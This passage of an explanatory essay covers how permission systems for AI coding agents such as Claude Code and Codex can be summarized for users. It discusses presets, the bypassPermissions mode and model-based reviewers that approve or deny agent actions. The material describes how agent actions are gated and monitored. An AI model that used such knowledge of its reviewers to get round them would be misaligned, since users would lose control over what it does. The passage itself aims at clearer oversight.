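No preset suits every user. Michael and Roesner give the example of a policy that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. It would block someone who uses a specialist travel agency and permit too much for someone who never wants to share those details. If a safe preset prevents ordinary work, users may switch to a much broader one. Claude Code lets users make that switch harder by disabling bypassPermissions mode in their own settings, although they can presumably remove that setting again.

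### Decisions made by a model

A tool can't fully summarize an agent's permissions when a model makes some of the decisions. It can show which calls go to an automated reviewer, but not which ones the reviewer will approve. The reviewer's written rules are useful background, but they don't determine the outcome the way a deny rule does.

OpenAI states that Codex's review policy denies critical-risk actions, requires enough user authorisation for high-risk ones, and can allow low-risk and medium-risk ones. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run. These rules are set in advance, so a permissions summary could include them, but a model still determines whether a particular action is medium or high risk.

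The Codex app displays each automatic review with a status such as "Approved" or "Denied", and may include the reviewer's assessment of the risk and of the user's authorisation. Users can see what happened and have a reason to question a poor decision, but they can't tell from this what the reviewer will do next time.

An accurate summary would therefore need to list "a model decides" as a separate outcome, alongside "runs without asking", "you decide" and "blocked". Labelling calls that a model decides on as "needs approval" would repeat the problem Michael and Roesner found in the Claude chatbot, where users could reasonably expect to give the approval themselves. Hooks that run arbitrary programs would need a similar label.
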